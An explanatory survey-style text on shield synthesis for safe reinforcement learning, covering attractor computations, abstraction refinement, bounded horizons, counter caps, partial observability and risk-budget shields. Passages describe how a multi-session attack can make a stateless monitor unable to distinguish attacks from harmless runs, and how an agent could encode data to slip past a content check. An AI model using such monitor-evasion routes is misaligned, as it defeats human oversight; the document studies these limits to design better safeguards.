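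Fixed sequences of moves are the easiest attacks to understand, but an attack that reacts to the system can be shorter. In one example, the environment can win in four steps with a fixed sequence, or in two by reacting to the system's choice of y. It first plays x = 7, and the specification then requires the next y to be greater than 9 if the current y is negative, and at most 9 otherwise. If the current y is negative, the environment next plays x = 10, which requires the next y to be less than 10. Otherwise it plays x = 18, which requires the next y to be greater than 18. No integer meets both requirements in either case.

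Rodríguez and colleagues prove that if no shield exists for a safety specification in this logic, a long enough search will find a reactive attack. This would fail for the robot at the depot, which can load any number of units and so outlast an attack of any fixed length. But in the Boolean game, infinitely many answers reduce to finitely many combinations, so the attractor computation finds every losing state after finitely many rounds.

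In tests on eight industrial specifications, each in two versions, the Boolean method searched for fixed sequences of up to 100 steps in 8 to 14 seconds, after 3 to 7 seconds of preparation. Searching for attacks that react took between about six minutes and an hour and a half for 10 steps. For 20 steps, only half of the 16 searches finished.

The attacks can also reveal errors in the model. In a drone example, one attack works because the modelled wind is too strong for any response to counter. Another works because the wind can reverse direction from one step to the next, which the designer may consider unrealistic. Limiting the wind in the model could then make a shield possible, but the shield's guarantee would depend on real wind staying within those limits.

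### Grids over continuous states

The rule about x and y already divides the states into groups, but the movement of a satellite or a pendulum usually doesn't. Designers therefore often divide a continuous state space into a grid of rectangular cells. *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2024) says that an action leads from one cell to another if it can take at least one state in the first cell to a state in the second. A cell is safe if it contains only safe states and some action leads only to safe cells.

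A grid can fail even when the real system is safe. In the simplest example from Brorholt and colleagues, a point circles the origin at a constant distance, so if it starts outside a round obstacle in the centre, it never touches it. They divided the plane into square cells and marked those that touch the obstacle as unsafe. Some states in neighbouring cells move into the marked cells, so the neighbours became unsafe too, and eventually every cell did. This happens because the environment in the abstract game can switch to a different state within the cell at every step and so gradually move the point inwards, which no real trajectory does.

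Smaller cells reduce this effect, but they can make the computation much slower. Brorholt and colleagues instead changed the coordinates. If the grid's axes are angle and distance from the origin, the edge of the obstacle runs parallel to the grid lines and each trajectory stays at the same distance, so no further cells become unsafe. They prove that a shield computed in the new coordinates is also safe in the original ones, provided the computation accounts for every original state that corresponds to a cell.

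They applied this idea to a satellite that must avoid obstacles, a ball that the agent must keep bouncing, and a cart that balances a pole.

| System | Cells, original grid | Time | Cells, new grid | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite | 176,400 | 161 s | 27,300 | 10 s |
| Bouncing ball | 520,000 | 19 min | 650 | 1.3 s |
| Cart and pole | 900 | 0.5 s | 400 | 0.2 s |

The ball's energy stays constant while it is in the air, so energy and velocity make good coordinates. Energy and height are a poor choice because they don't show whether the ball is rising or falling. In a grid that used energy and height, every cell was marked unsafe.

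For the cart and pole, Brorholt and colleagues knew of no suitable constant quantity. A grid of 20 by 20 cells in the original coordinates again left no safe cell. They stopped the computation after three rounds and averaged the upper and lower boundaries where the permitted actions change. They fitted a curve to this average and used the distance from the curve as a new coordinate. With this coordinate, a grid of the same size produced a shield. This suggests that a designer can sometimes find good coordinates by experiment, but it does not guarantee that such coordinates exist.

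### Simulated transitions and states outside the grid

Computing which cells an action can reach is difficult. For the bouncing ball, a guaranteed analysis took 41 hours, whereas the 19-minute figure in the table comes from simulating a sample of states from each cell. The safety proof requires the abstraction to include everything the real system can do, and a sample may miss a rare transition.

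Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues (2025) turned this approach into an automatic tool, *Uppaal Coshy*, that accepts a wide range of models. For the ball, it computed a grid of 1,430,000 cells in 218 seconds. After the change to energy and velocity, it needed only 1,300 cells and 5 seconds. They trained an agent behind a shield from the larger grid and simulated 10,000 two-minute runs. None was unsafe, which puts the probability of failure below about 0.05% per run with 99% confidence. This is strong statistical evidence for the simulated ball, but it doesn't prove that every possible run is safe.

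The tool also needs limits for each quantity, although the ball's speed and height have no obvious maximum. It sends every state outside the limits to one extra cell, which the play can never leave. By default, the tool reports an error when a state falls outside the limits. The user can instead treat the extra cell as unsafe or safe, or have the tool classify it by sampling states outside the grid. Brorholt and colleagues found that treating the cell as unsafe makes the shield forbid hitting a ball that is already very fast.

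Treating the cell as safe is more permissive but can be wrong for quantities that later return to the grid. If a designer puts all charges above 10 in such a cell for the robot whose road may stay closed forever, a robot that leaves with 11 units will count as safe forever, although the environment can strand it. The group "at least 3" in the earlier abstraction avoids this mistake because the environment can move the play from there back to 2 units.

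### Refinement that never ends

Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, which Clarke and others introduced in 2000, automates the search for useful distinctions. In the version for games, the solver starts with a coarse abstraction. If the system player wins the abstract game, the solver has found a shield and stops. If the environment wins, the solver checks whether the environment's attack also works in the real game. If it does, no shield exists. Otherwise the attack is spurious, and the solver adds predicates that rule it out.

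Suppose the robot with the guarantee about the road has just left its base with ten units. With only the predicates "x is zero" and "x is at least one", the environment appears to win in one round. Ten units cannot run out that quickly, so the solver adds the threshold 2. The environment's next attack closes the road twice, but ten units are enough to survive that too. The solver adds the threshold 3, and the system player then wins. If the robot had started at base, the solver would not have refined the abstraction at all, because staying there is safe even in the coarsest one. The solver stops refining at the first shield it finds, which may be far from the most permissive one.

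For systems without an opponent, *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement for Generalized Graph Transformation Systems (Full Version)* (2025) proves that adding suitable predicates always eliminates the spurious attack. *The Impact of Alternation* (2017) obtains such predicates from a proof that the attack is impossible. It reports that this often, but not always, proves safety in practice. There may be infinitely many spurious attacks, in which case removing them one at a time never ends.

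A small bank shows how this can happen. It owes its customers b euros and has r euros in cash. In each round, a customer deposits or withdraws one euro, which changes both numbers by one, and the bank may then lend out one euro of its cash. The bank loses if it has no cash but still owes money. It starts with more cash than debt, and it is safe exactly as long as r is at least b. Both b and r can grow without limit.

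Suppose the solver can only add predicates that compare b or r with a fixed number, and N is the largest number so far. The environment makes deposits until both quantities are in the group "at least N", then makes withdrawals. The abstract game allows the cash to shrink while the debt stays at N or more, so the bank appears to fail. This attack is spurious, but raising N only makes the next one longer. Adding the predicate "r is at least b" ends the search at once, because deposits and withdrawals never change the difference between r and b. Whether the search ends therefore depends on whether the solver considers predicates that compare the two quantities.

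Refinement can also run forever when no shield exists. At the depot, the robot can defeat any attack of fixed length by loading enough units, so a solver that examines these attacks one at a time keeps adding thresholds. *Automated Approach for Solving Infinite-state Polynomial Reachability Games* (2026) notes that refinement may not terminate if a strategy needs unbounded loops, as the environment's strategy does here. It adds that these methods are incomplete for systems whose states do not fall into finitely many groups of interchangeable states.

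No choice of predicates removes the risk of non-termination in general. If a finite abstraction yields a shield, it also yields a controlled invariant that can be written as a combination of the abstraction's predicates. But for any formal language in which a program can check candidate invariants, some games have a shield and no controlled invariant expressible in that language. Refinement therefore moves the risk of non-termination from the attractor computation to the search for predicates. *Partial Predicate Abstraction and Counter-Example Guided Refinement* (2017) also attributes this risk to the undecidability of checking infinite-state systems.

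Refinement can go on forever even for a finite system if the predicates suit it badly. *Predicate Abstraction with Under-approximation Refinement* describes a program with only one real state on which its method never stops refining, although checking that state directly would give the answer.

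## The case for bounding the horizon, the counters or the memory

Refinement can run forever because nothing limits the search, so an engineer can always make it stop by imposing a limit. How much this weakens the guarantee depends on what is limited. Every robot eventually stops working and every computer has finite storage, so a guarantee for the next million steps, or for counters up to a million, may seem as good as an unbounded one.

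### What a stopped computation guarantees

Let Aₖ again be the set that the attractor computation has reached after k rounds. From any state outside Aₖ, the system player can stay safe for k rounds, but the computation has not yet determined whether the player can stay safe in round k + 1.

For the robot that should never leave its base, Aₖ is the set of states in which the robot is away and its charge x is at most k. If an engineer stops the solver after 100 rounds and builds a shield that permits every action leading outside A₁₀₀, the shield lets the robot leave with 101 units. The environment then closes the road, and the robot's only possible move takes it to 100 units, which is inside A₁₀₀, so the shield has no action left to permit. If the road stays closed, the charge reaches zero in the 101st round after departure. If the solver runs for a million rounds instead, the shield lets the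 robot leave with 1,000,001 units, and the same failure happens later.

From a state outside A₁₀₀, the system player can be sure only of reaching a state outside A₉₉. The states outside Aₖ therefore do not form a controlled invariant, a set that would protect the robot for ever. *Computing robust control invariant sets of constrained nonlinear systems* (2020) makes the same point about control theory, where an unfinished computation gives a set that is too large and so of little use for designing a controller.

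If a mission has a fixed length, a shield can use the unfinished sets correctly by counting down. With j rounds left, it permits only actions that lead outside Aⱼ₋₁. Such an action exists whenever the play is outside Aⱼ, so the play stays safe until the last round. With 100 rounds left, the robot may leave with 100 units, and with 10 rounds left it needs only 10. This gives the agent more freedom than the shield for unlimited time, which never lets the robot leave. But the robot may end the mission on a closed road with one unit left, so someone has to be ready to collect it.

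For some continuous systems, a computation stopped after finitely many rounds can still guarantee safety for all time. *Computing Robust Controlled Invariant Sets of Linear Systems* (2016) adds a safety margin ρ to each round, so a state survives only if some action leads into the previous set with at least ρ to spare. The computation stops when every state in the old set lies within ρ of the new one. The margin then covers the difference between the two sets, so the new set is a controlled invariant. This stopping condition would never be met for the robot's unbounded charge, because each round would raise the required charge by 1 + ρ and the old set would always contain states more than ρ from the new one.

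*Computing Controlled Invariant Sets of Nonlinear Control-Affine Systems* (2023) calls methods that shrink a large set "outside-in" and contrasts them with "inside-out" methods, which start from a known invariant and enlarge it. For the robot whose road never closes for more than two rounds in a row, the engineer can start with "at base" and repeatedly add the states from which the robot is sure to reach the current set in one round. If c is the number of closed rounds so far, the first step adds the "away" states with c = 2 and at least one unit, the second adds those with c = 1 and at least two units, and the third adds those with c = 0 and at least three.

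Three rounds give the exact rule, "leave with at least 3 units". After only two rounds, the shield would keep the robot at base, because every departure starts with c = 0. An inside-out computation that stops early is therefore overcautious but still safe.

### A short look-ahead that ends in a safe place

A shield can run a similar check while the agent acts. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (2019) assumes a backup policy and a set of states from which this policy stays safe forever. Before the agent's action takes effect, the shield simulates the next state and then up to N steps of the backup policy. If the backup policy reaches the safe set without a violation, the shield allows the action. Otherwise the backup policy takes over, and it can still reach the safe set because the previous check confirmed a safe route from the current state.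 *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics* (2019) points out that this protects the system over an infinite horizon, although each check covers only finitely many steps.

The robot's backup policy is to go home as soon as the road opens. If the road can stay closed for at most two rounds, a look-ahead of three steps after departure confirms that leaving with three units is safe. A look-ahead of two steps does not, so the robot stays at base. If the road can stay closed for ever, no finite look-ahead confirms that leaving is safe, so the robot correctly stays at base.

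The method depends on knowing a safe set in advance. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026), a review of three such methods, assumes one. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) learns the system's dynamics from data, but it also takes the backup policy and its invariant set as given.

Once safety is ensured this way, a longer look-ahead can serve other purposes. Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025), in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, start from a controller that is already safe and simulate several steps to choose the safe action that best serves the agent's goal. A longer horizon makes the agent less short-sighted but takes more computation, and its length does not affect safety.

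### Bounded Prescience Shielding on Atari games

Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues (2021), in *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience*, tested look-ahead without a known safe set. The Atari emulator does not expose the games' rules, so there was no model from which to compute a shield in advance. The researchers wrote 43 safety properties for about 30 games, such as that the player's gun must not overheat. All the trained agents violated the same 24 properties, and only four properties held for every agent.

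The shield uses the emulator to look H steps ahead. It takes the agent's preferred action and searches for a continuation that stays safe for all H steps. If there is none, it tries the agent's next choice. One safe continuation is enough because the games are deterministic after the start. Against an opponent, the shield would need a safe response to every possible move.

With n actions and H steps there are up to nᴴ continuations, or about 1.9 million for 18 actions and five steps. The shield avoids most of this work by first trying the path the agent would follow anyway.

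Looking three steps ahead was enough to repair all the violated properties that the researchers considered simple. They then tested two agents, DQN and IQN, with a look-ahead of five steps and 30 starts per property. Both agents satisfied every "shallow" property, meaning one whose violations can always be avoided within the last ten frames. But 26 of the 43 properties still failed in every run of DQN, and 21 in every run of IQN. In the bowling game, for example, a ball misses the pins hundreds of frames after the throw, which is much further than this search looks ahead.

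If the shield finds no safe continuation, it lets the agent take any action. This still meets the paper's definition of bounded safety, which requires a safe path only where one exists. The shield therefore offers no protection in states where a violation within H steps is unavoidable. The tool by Pranger and Könighofer instead allows the lowest-risk actions when none meets the chosen threshold. That can reduce the chance of harm in a game with random events, but it can't help a robot that the environment is certain to strand.

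### Looking further ahead with learned models

*Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2023) illustrates the problem with a robot that can see two steps ahead. It avoids a nearby vat of acid but steps onto a conveyor belt that carries it into another. The paper's shield simulates 15 steps in a learned model instead of the emulator. Errors build up in longer simulations, so a second learned component estimates the danger beyond step 15 and extends the look-ahead to 30 steps.

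Before each action, the shield samples 512 futures in which the agent follows its current policy. It accepts the action if at least 99% of them appear safe, aiming for a true probability of safety of at least 90%. The nine-point gap allows for errors in the estimate. The theorem for learned models guarantees this accuracy with only about 75% confidence at 512 samples, and only if the model's error in each step is at most 0.003.

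In single training runs of ten million steps, the shield reduced violations in the game *KungFuMaster* from 427,476 to 10,936. In *Enduro*, a driving game, violations fell only from 167,933 to 132,147, and a different, unshielded agent had 108,000. Goodall and Belardinelli acknowledge that their method gives up the strict guarantees of classical shields. Its learned parts are least reliable early in training.

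A more recent approach looks ahead by whole manoeuvres. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026), the agent chooses among options such as "drive to the next crossing". The shield learns the probability that an entire option will stay safe, using only safety estimates for single steps. If there are finitely many states and every option ends within N steps, the exact version of this calculation reaches its fixpoint after at most N rounds, whatever the initial guess, because no option lasts long enough for that guess to affect the result.

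In a simulated city, this shield reduced violations by 87% compared with an agent that used the same options without a shield, even though it was still learning its estimates. But it evaluates only the current option, so a car can safely reach a crossing where every next option is dangerous.

### Why probabilistic shields need a horizon

When some risk is unavoidable, a finite horizon can be necessary for the shield to work at all. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, define a shield that compares the risks of the available actions. Let v(s, a) be the probability of a violation if the agent takes action a in state s and then acts as safely as possible. Let v*(s) be the lowest such value in state s. For a chosen number δ between 0 and 1, the shield permits the actions

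{ a : δ · v(s, a) ≤ v*(s) }.

With δ = 0.5, the shield allows actions with up to twice the risk of the safest one. With δ = 1, it allows only the safest actions, and with δ = 0 it blocks nothing. If some action has no risk, any positive δ blocks every action that carries any risk.

If each round brings at least a one-in-a-thousand chance of an accident, whatever the agent does, the risk is at least about 1% over 10 rounds, 63% over 1,000 rounds and more than 99.99% over 10,000 rounds. Without a time limit, v(s, a) equals one for every action, so the shield cannot distinguish between actions and permits all of them. Over ten rounds, the same shield can distinguish an action with a 1% risk from one with a 5% risk and block the riskier one.

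Jansen and colleagues chose a finite horizon partly because the long-run probability of a violation is often one. They also learn a model of the opponents' behaviour from data, and errors in that model add up over time. A short horizon also reduces the computation, since the shield can ignore opponents too far away to matter.

They tested a ten-step shield on *Pac-Man*, a game in which the player collects dots in a maze while ghosts chase them. The shield doesn't need to track which dots remain, which reduces one maze from about 10⁵⁰ states to 10¹². The table gives the share of games won during 300 training episodes.

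| Maze | Ghosts | Won, no shield | Won, shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7 | 1 | 4% | 84% |
| 17 × 6 | 2 | 4% | 40% |
| 17 × 10 | 3 | 1% | 7% |
| 27 × 25 | 4 | 0% | 0% |

With three or four ghosts, ten steps are too few to keep them from encircling the player. The shield still postponed capture in the largest maze, where the average score rose from −129 to 340.

Even with a longer horizon, v(s, a) assumes that the agent will act as safely as possible afterwards, but the shield doesn't make it do so. Heck and colleagues give an example with three states in a row. In each of the first two, the agent can choose a harmless action or one with a 10% chance of disaster. The third state carries a 10% risk whatever the agent does. In each of the first two states, the harmless action therefore has a total risk of 10% and the other 19%, so a shield with δ = 0.5 permits either. An agent that takes the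 risky action both times has a 27.1% chance of disaster (1 − 0.9³). To keep the total risk below a fixed threshold without blocking more than necessary, a shield may have to consider the history.

Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs*, combine a finite horizon with an invariant. They look for a set that some policy can keep the system inside for N steps with probability at least 1 − ε. If the system is still in the set after N steps, the same guarantee applies again. Over m such periods, the right policy keeps the system safe with probability at least (1 − ε)ᵐ. For N = 10 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 99% over 10 steps but about 37% over 1,000.

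The policy must track how many steps remain in the current period. Hashimoto and colleagues warn that a shield cannot freely combine actions from its lists for different stages, because each action is safe only with a suitable continuation. They also use separate data to construct the set and to certify it, since a set fitted to one dataset might look safer on that data than it is.

### Forbidding high values or merging them

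A cap on a counter makes the game finite without limiting how long it lasts. But the engineer must decide what happens above the cap. Suppose the robot should never leave its base, and its model covers charges only up to 100 units, although the real charge can go higher.

One option is to count charges above 100 as violations. This is sound, because a shield that wins the capped game also keeps the real charge at 100 or below, where the model is exact. But at base with 100 units, the robot breaks the cap if it stays, and the environment can strand it if it leaves, so that state is losing. The state at base with 99 units is also losing, since staying there leads to 100, and the same argument continues down to zero. The solver therefore reports that no shield exists, although in the real game the robot can safely stay at base.

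A designer can instead forbid the environment to exceed the cap, for instance by assuming that no more than 100 jobs ever wait in a queue. This makes the game easier to win, but the guarantee no longer holds once more than 100 jobs are waiting.

The other choice is to merge all charges from 100 upwards into one state, "100 or more". The designer then has to decide what happens when the robot uses a unit of charge in this state, and that decision determines whether the shield is safe.

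| Model of values above the cap | When it is sound | Robot that should never leave, cap 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as violations | Always | Finds no shield |
| Merge them; the environment chooses whether a subtraction leads below the cap | Always | Never leave |
| Merge them and treat them as exactly 100 | If a higher value never hurts the system player | Never leave |
| Merge them; subtractions never lead below the cap | Only if real values above the cap never fall below it | Leave with 100 units, and run out |

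Treating higher values as exactly 100 works for a battery, because extra charge does no harm. If charging physically stops at 100 units, the third model describes the battery exactly. The same treatment fails for a queue if the rule is that a machine must not shut down while jobs are waiting. With 150 jobs in the queue, the shield would treat it as empty after 100 were processed and permit a shutdown with 50 jobs left.

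Some caps lose nothing, such as treating all counts of 3 or more as one value for the robot whose road never closes for more than two rounds in a row. A spending limit can itself serve as the cap, since any total above it is already a violation. But no program can compute a sufficient cap for every game with two counters, since such a program could solve the halting problem.

### Forgetting part of the past

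Limiting the agent's own memory doesn't make the game smaller, because that memory isn't part of the game. Limiting the record that the specification needs can make an infinite game finite, but it raises the same question as capping a counter.

Suppose a shop's agent must never refund an order twice, and its shield stores only the last 1,000 refunds. If the shield treats every order missing from this record as not yet refunded, the agent can refund an old order again once the first refund drops out of the record. The shield could instead block refunds for every order old enough that an earlier refund could have dropped out. The agent would then never refund an order twice, but some customers with old orders would not get the money they are owed.

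### Every real machine is finite

The most general argument for a bound is that infinite games do not occur on real computers. An Atari console has 128 bytes of memory, so Giacobbe and colleagues describe its games as large but finite. An attractor computation on such a game must end. But 128 bytes can hold about 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸ different contents, so the guarantee of termination was of no practical use to them, and they searched a few steps ahead instead.

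A single counter can cause the same difficulty. If the robot's charge is a 64-bit number, the plain iteration adds one "away" state per round and stops after about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ rounds. At a million rounds a second, this takes about 584,000 years. A 32-bit counter would take 72 minutes. Storage is also a problem for tools that list every state separately, as Pranger and Könighofer's currently does. One bit for each value of a 64-bit counter would fill more than two million terabytes.

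Bounding the horizon can take much less computation than relying on the size of the counter. A robot that makes one move per second for ten years plays about 315 million rounds. At the same solver speed, computing a countdown shield for the whole period would take a little over five minutes. This works because each round of this game is easy to compute. With several interacting counters, the formulas can grow from round to round, and even a few hundred rounds may be too many.

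The infinite version of the robot game is easier still, because a short proof replaces half a million years of computation. One acceleration lemma covers every charge at once, and checking the invariant "at base" takes a single round of reasoning. Neither step goes through the counter's values one by one, so neither gets harder as the counter grows.

The proof about unbounded numbers leaves out overflow in real counters. On many machines, adding one to the largest 64-bit number gives zero. This is harmless for the robot at base, which is safe with any charge. It is dangerous for a counter that records how much money an agent has spent, because the shield would then allow the agent to spend the whole budget again. A counter that rises by one a million times a second would take the same 584,000 years to overflow, but one that adds up amounts chosen by the agent could overflow after two transactions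 unless the program checks for it.

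## When the agent's memory has to be part of the game

The proof that one shield covers every agent can ignore the agent's memory as long as that memory affects only which action the agent proposes. But a note that another program reads can also change what happens next, and a shield that cannot observe everything has to keep its own record. The game's state then has to include the note or record, and if either can grow without limit, the game may become infinite.

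### Rules about the past and rules about hidden contents

Many safety rules refer to what the agent did earlier, for example "never delete a file without a backup". To enforce this rule, the shield can track every backup and change that passes through it, using one bit per file to record whether a current backup exists. The size of this record depends on the rule and the number of files, not on how much the agent remembers. If there is no limit on the number of files, the record is unbounded even if the agent has no memory.

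A shield that relies only on observations and actions cannot check a rule about what the agent holds in its own memory. Cano Córdoba's doctoral thesis, *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), defines an agent as a function from past observations and actions to the probabilities of its next action, and a safety property as a set of permitted sequences of observations and actions. Neither definition describes the agent's internal workings. Suppose a shop requires its agent to forget a customer's card number after the payment. One agent erases the number, and another keeps it but never uses it. Both produce the same observations and actions, so the shield cannot tell them apart.

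The designer can replace the rule with one about actions. The rule "Never send a card number after the payment" works if the shield can recognize the number in a message, but the agent might encode it. The rule "After reading a card number, send messages only to the payment provider" needs one extra bit and works for any encoding, though it also blocks harmless messages. A third option is to keep the numbers in an external database, so that reading and erasing them become actions the shield can check, but this does not stop the agent from remembering a number it has read.

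### Files that affect later outcomes

An external store has to be part of the game if its contents can affect anything besides the agent's own proposals. A diary that only the agent reads can be left out, however long it gets. But if the agent writes a script and runs it later, the game has to include the script's text, because the action "run the script" may be harmless or disastrous depending on that text. Two situations that differ only in the script therefore have to be different game states.

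Baheri and Wei require that everything relevant to the result of a tool call appear either in the description of the call or in the shield's list of true-or-false facts. For the script, one fact could be "the file contains only approved commands", which the shield updates whenever the file changes. A cruder shield could forbid running any file the agent has edited. If the designer accepts neither, the game state has to include the file's text. A text of unlimited length can store two counters, so if the scripts can read and change it, no procedure can solve every game of this kind.

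The shield also has to be able to observe the relevant part of the store. Wu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Does Not Compose*, prove a limit on monitors for agents that work through many sessions in a row. The monitor keeps no record between sessions, although it may see notes that the agent recalls. Let Vᵢ be everything it sees in session i. An attacker spreads an attack over several sessions, and the theorem assumes that the whole sequence V₁, …, V_N has the same probability distribution in attacked runs as in certain harmless ones. Then

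P(alarm in an attacked run) = P(alarm in a harmless run).

The alarm depends only on what the monitor sees, which has the same distribution in these attacks as in the matching harmless runs. A monitor that catches 95% of the attacks therefore also raises an alarm in 95% of those harmless runs, however capable it is. If some separate record always differs between the two kinds of run, checking that record can catch every attack without a false alarm.

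Suppose a shop's monitor sees the amount and the reason for each refund but not the order number. Refunding one order twice then looks the same as refunding two similar orders. Even keeping everything it has ever seen would not let the monitor tell them apart, but a ledger of order numbers would. If the monitor did see the order numbers but discarded them after each session, keeping them would be enough. The theorem does not cover this second case, and Wu and colleagues stress that restarting a monitor does not by itself make the two kinds of run indistinguishable. In both cases the ledger is part of the game state and grows with every refund.

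### When the shield cannot see the whole state

Suppose a robot comes to a fork where one of two bridges is down. It cannot see which one, and it cannot turn back. Both possible states are winning under full information, because the robot could take the intact bridge, but no single action is safe in both. The shield therefore has to keep the robot away from the fork unless a sign along the way has shown which bridge is down, and in that case it has to store what the sign showed.

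The general method tracks a belief set B, which contains every game state consistent with the observations and actions so far. After action a and a new observation o, the new belief set is

B′ = { δ(g, l, a) : g ∈ B, l ∈ L, and δ(g, l, a) is consistent with o }.

The solver then treats belief sets as the states of a new safety game, in which a belief set is unsafe if it contains an unsafe state. A game with N states has at most 2ᴺ − 1 non-empty belief sets, so the computation still ends, but 20 states can produce more than a million belief sets.

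Shielding under partial observability is harder if the belief also includes probabilities. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) describes the standard model, in which the agent infers from the history how likely each state is. Even two hidden states allow infinitely many such beliefs. Absolute safety, however, depends only on which states are possible. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) therefore uses a shield that maps the set of possible states to a list of safe actions, and builds it from sub-shields that limit how large the set can become.

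The shield keeps the belief set as its own memory and updates it from observations and executed actions, without reading the agent's notes. If the hidden quantity is unbounded, there may be infinitely many belief sets, although in some games the shield can replace the belief set with a short summary. For example, if the shield cannot measure a robot's exact charge, it needs to track only the lowest charge the robot could have, because more charge never makes the robot less safe.

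### Observations that arrive late

Cano Córdoba studies games in which the agent and its shield do not yet know the environment's last δ moves. They know their own recent actions, and a register stores the last μ of them. The shield bases its decisions on the latest observed state and this register.

In one of the thesis's examples, a robot on a 7-by-9 grid must avoid the fields (4, 4) and (6, 7). In each round the robot moves one field or stays, and then the environment may push it one field. Observations arrive one round late. Suppose the latest observed position is (2, 5) and the robot has since moved up. It is now on (2, 6) or a neighbouring field, so it can safely move right, even if the environment pushes it again.

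Without the register, the shield cannot rule out that the robot moved down to (2, 4) and the environment then pushed it right to (3, 4). From there, moving right would take it onto (4, 4), so the shield has to block the move. In another of the thesis's examples, a player loses the game if it forgets its last action. Switching between actions a and b may be unsafe in either direction, so a player that cannot tell which of the two it took last has no safe choice.

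The algorithm first solves the game without delay, then increases the delay one round at a time. With delay d, it allows an action if the solution for delay d − 1 allows that action in every state that could be the next observation. The oldest action in a full register narrows down these states. With a shorter register, the algorithm must consider every action the robot might have taken, so the shield may block more. The algorithm also removes actions that would leave the player without a safe move later.

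A register as long as the delay is always sufficient. Chen and others showed that a game with a delay of δ rounds is equivalent to one without delay. Once the first observation has arrived, each state of the equivalent game consists of an observed state and the last δ actions. With the five moves of the grid example, a delay of three rounds gives 125 possible registers for each observed state, and a delay of ten rounds gives almost ten million. Computing time grows exponentially with the length of the register but only linearly with the delay. If the delay has no upper limit, no register of fixed length can always cover it.

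### A shield with a risk budget

A shield that allows some risk may need memory even when the full state is visible. Heck and colleagues show this with an example in which the agent passes through three states. It can choose to take a 10% risk of disaster in each of the first two, and it cannot avoid a 10% risk in the third. The lowest possible total risk is 10%, so if the designer accepts 20%, the agent has a budget of 10 percentage points for extra risk.

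The shield charges each choice to this budget. Let v(s, a) again be the risk of taking action a in state s and acting as safely as possible afterwards, and v*(s) the lowest risk from s. A choice costs

(probability of having reached s along this path) × (v(s, a) − v*(s)).

In the first state, the risky action raises the risk from 10% to 19%, and this increase of 9 percentage points is within the budget. The play then reaches the second state with probability 0.9. The risky action there would add another 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 points, and the total of 17.1 would exceed the budget, so the shield blocks it. If the agent took the harmless action first, the risky action in the second state adds only 9 points, and the shield allows it. The shield's decision in the second state therefore depends on which action the agent took in the first.

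The shield needs only a running tally, however long the run becomes. If the agent makes random choices, the shield also needs the probabilities of those choices. Giving the risky action in the first state a probability of one half counts 4.5 points against the agent, whichever action it then takes. The shield therefore needs more information than a shield for absolute safety, but it still doesn't need the agent's memory.

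Such a tally keeps the risk within the limit in this example because all runs that avoid disaster follow the same path. It can fail if the play branches. In the five-state example, chance sends the play to one of two states, and the permitted risk is one half. A bad action in either state adds one half to the total risk, so the tally permits it in both, and taking it in both brings the total to one. Heck and colleagues call this shield optimistic because it assumes that the agent acts as safely as possible on the other branch. Their pessimistic shield assumes the worst about the other branch, so it is always safe, but it blocks the bad action in both states.

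A better shield fixes before the run which branch may use the allowance. Heck and colleagues build such shields from logged histories and choices. They add one permission at a time and keep it only if the worst-case risk of the whole shield stays within the limit. They update the shield only between runs, because if it granted the allowance during a run to whichever branch the play had reached, both branches would receive it in different runs, and the total risk would again be one.

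They also tested memoryless shields, which permit the same actions in a state regardless of how the play reached it. The table shows the share of the agent's choices that each of three kinds of shield allowed. All three kept the risk within the limit. The greedy agents ignored safety, and the random agent chose evenly among the available actions.

| Task and agent | Risk limit | Shield that allows only the safest actions | History-dependent shield | Memoryless shield |
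|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery corridor, greedy | 10% | 2.0% | 20.2% | 2.0% |
| Drone delivery, greedy | 20% | 20.7% | 65.6% | 23.9% |
| Power management, random | 5% | 79.8% | 84.1% | 98.9% |

In the first two tasks, most of the agent's freedom came from the history. In the third, the memoryless shield did better because it learned more from the same data. It allowed each logged choice after every history that ended in the same state. The memoryless shield can also be much smaller. With a greedy agent on the power management task, it used about 27 megabytes, compared with 391 for the history-dependent shield.

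### Environments that adapt to the agent

In a safety game, the environment player can already choose its moves in response to everything the agent has done. An environment that learns the agent's habits therefore cannot break an absolute guarantee, as long as it makes only moves that the model allows. A probabilistic guarantee is more vulnerable to such an environment, and Baheri and Wei explicitly exclude environments that adapt to the agent's identity.

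Suppose a human reviewer has to approve every payment and catches 99% of the faulty ones. After one agent submits 500 correct payments in a row, the reviewer may start approving its requests without reading them. A certificate based on the earlier logs would then underestimate the risk. The agent's private memory is still irrelevant, because the reviewer reacted only to visible requests. The designer could add a fact to the game, such as "the last 50 requests passed without changes", or assume that the reviewer catches nothing.

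The same problem arises with a single agent if the list of facts omits something important. Baheri and Wei's central assumption, the Markov property, is that this never happens. With h for the transcript, φ(h) for its facts and P for the transition probabilities, this means

P(next state = s′ | h, a) = P(s′ | φ(h), a).

Their Proposition 2 covers the case where this is only approximately true. Take any two transcripts with the same facts, followed by the same action, and compare the probabilities of each possible next state. Suppose that the absolute differences never add up to more than η. If the designer widens the margins of error by η, the certified risk over T steps rises by at most

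½ · T · η.

The factor of one half appears because each difference counts twice, once for the outcome that becomes less likely and once for the one that becomes more likely. At most η/2 of the probability can therefore move to a more dangerous outcome in each step. The file-system experiment had a horizon of ten calls and a risk budget of 5%, so with η = 0.01 the correction could use up the whole budget. The bound gives no guarantee for an unlimited horizon.

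### Testing the list of facts

Baheri and Wei test the Markov property on their logs. For each combination of facts and action with enough data, they test statistically whether the next state still depends on the previous one. If it does, the list of facts is missing information that helps predict the next state. They also estimate η from the largest difference they find and compare it with the differences that arise by chance when they shuffle the data.

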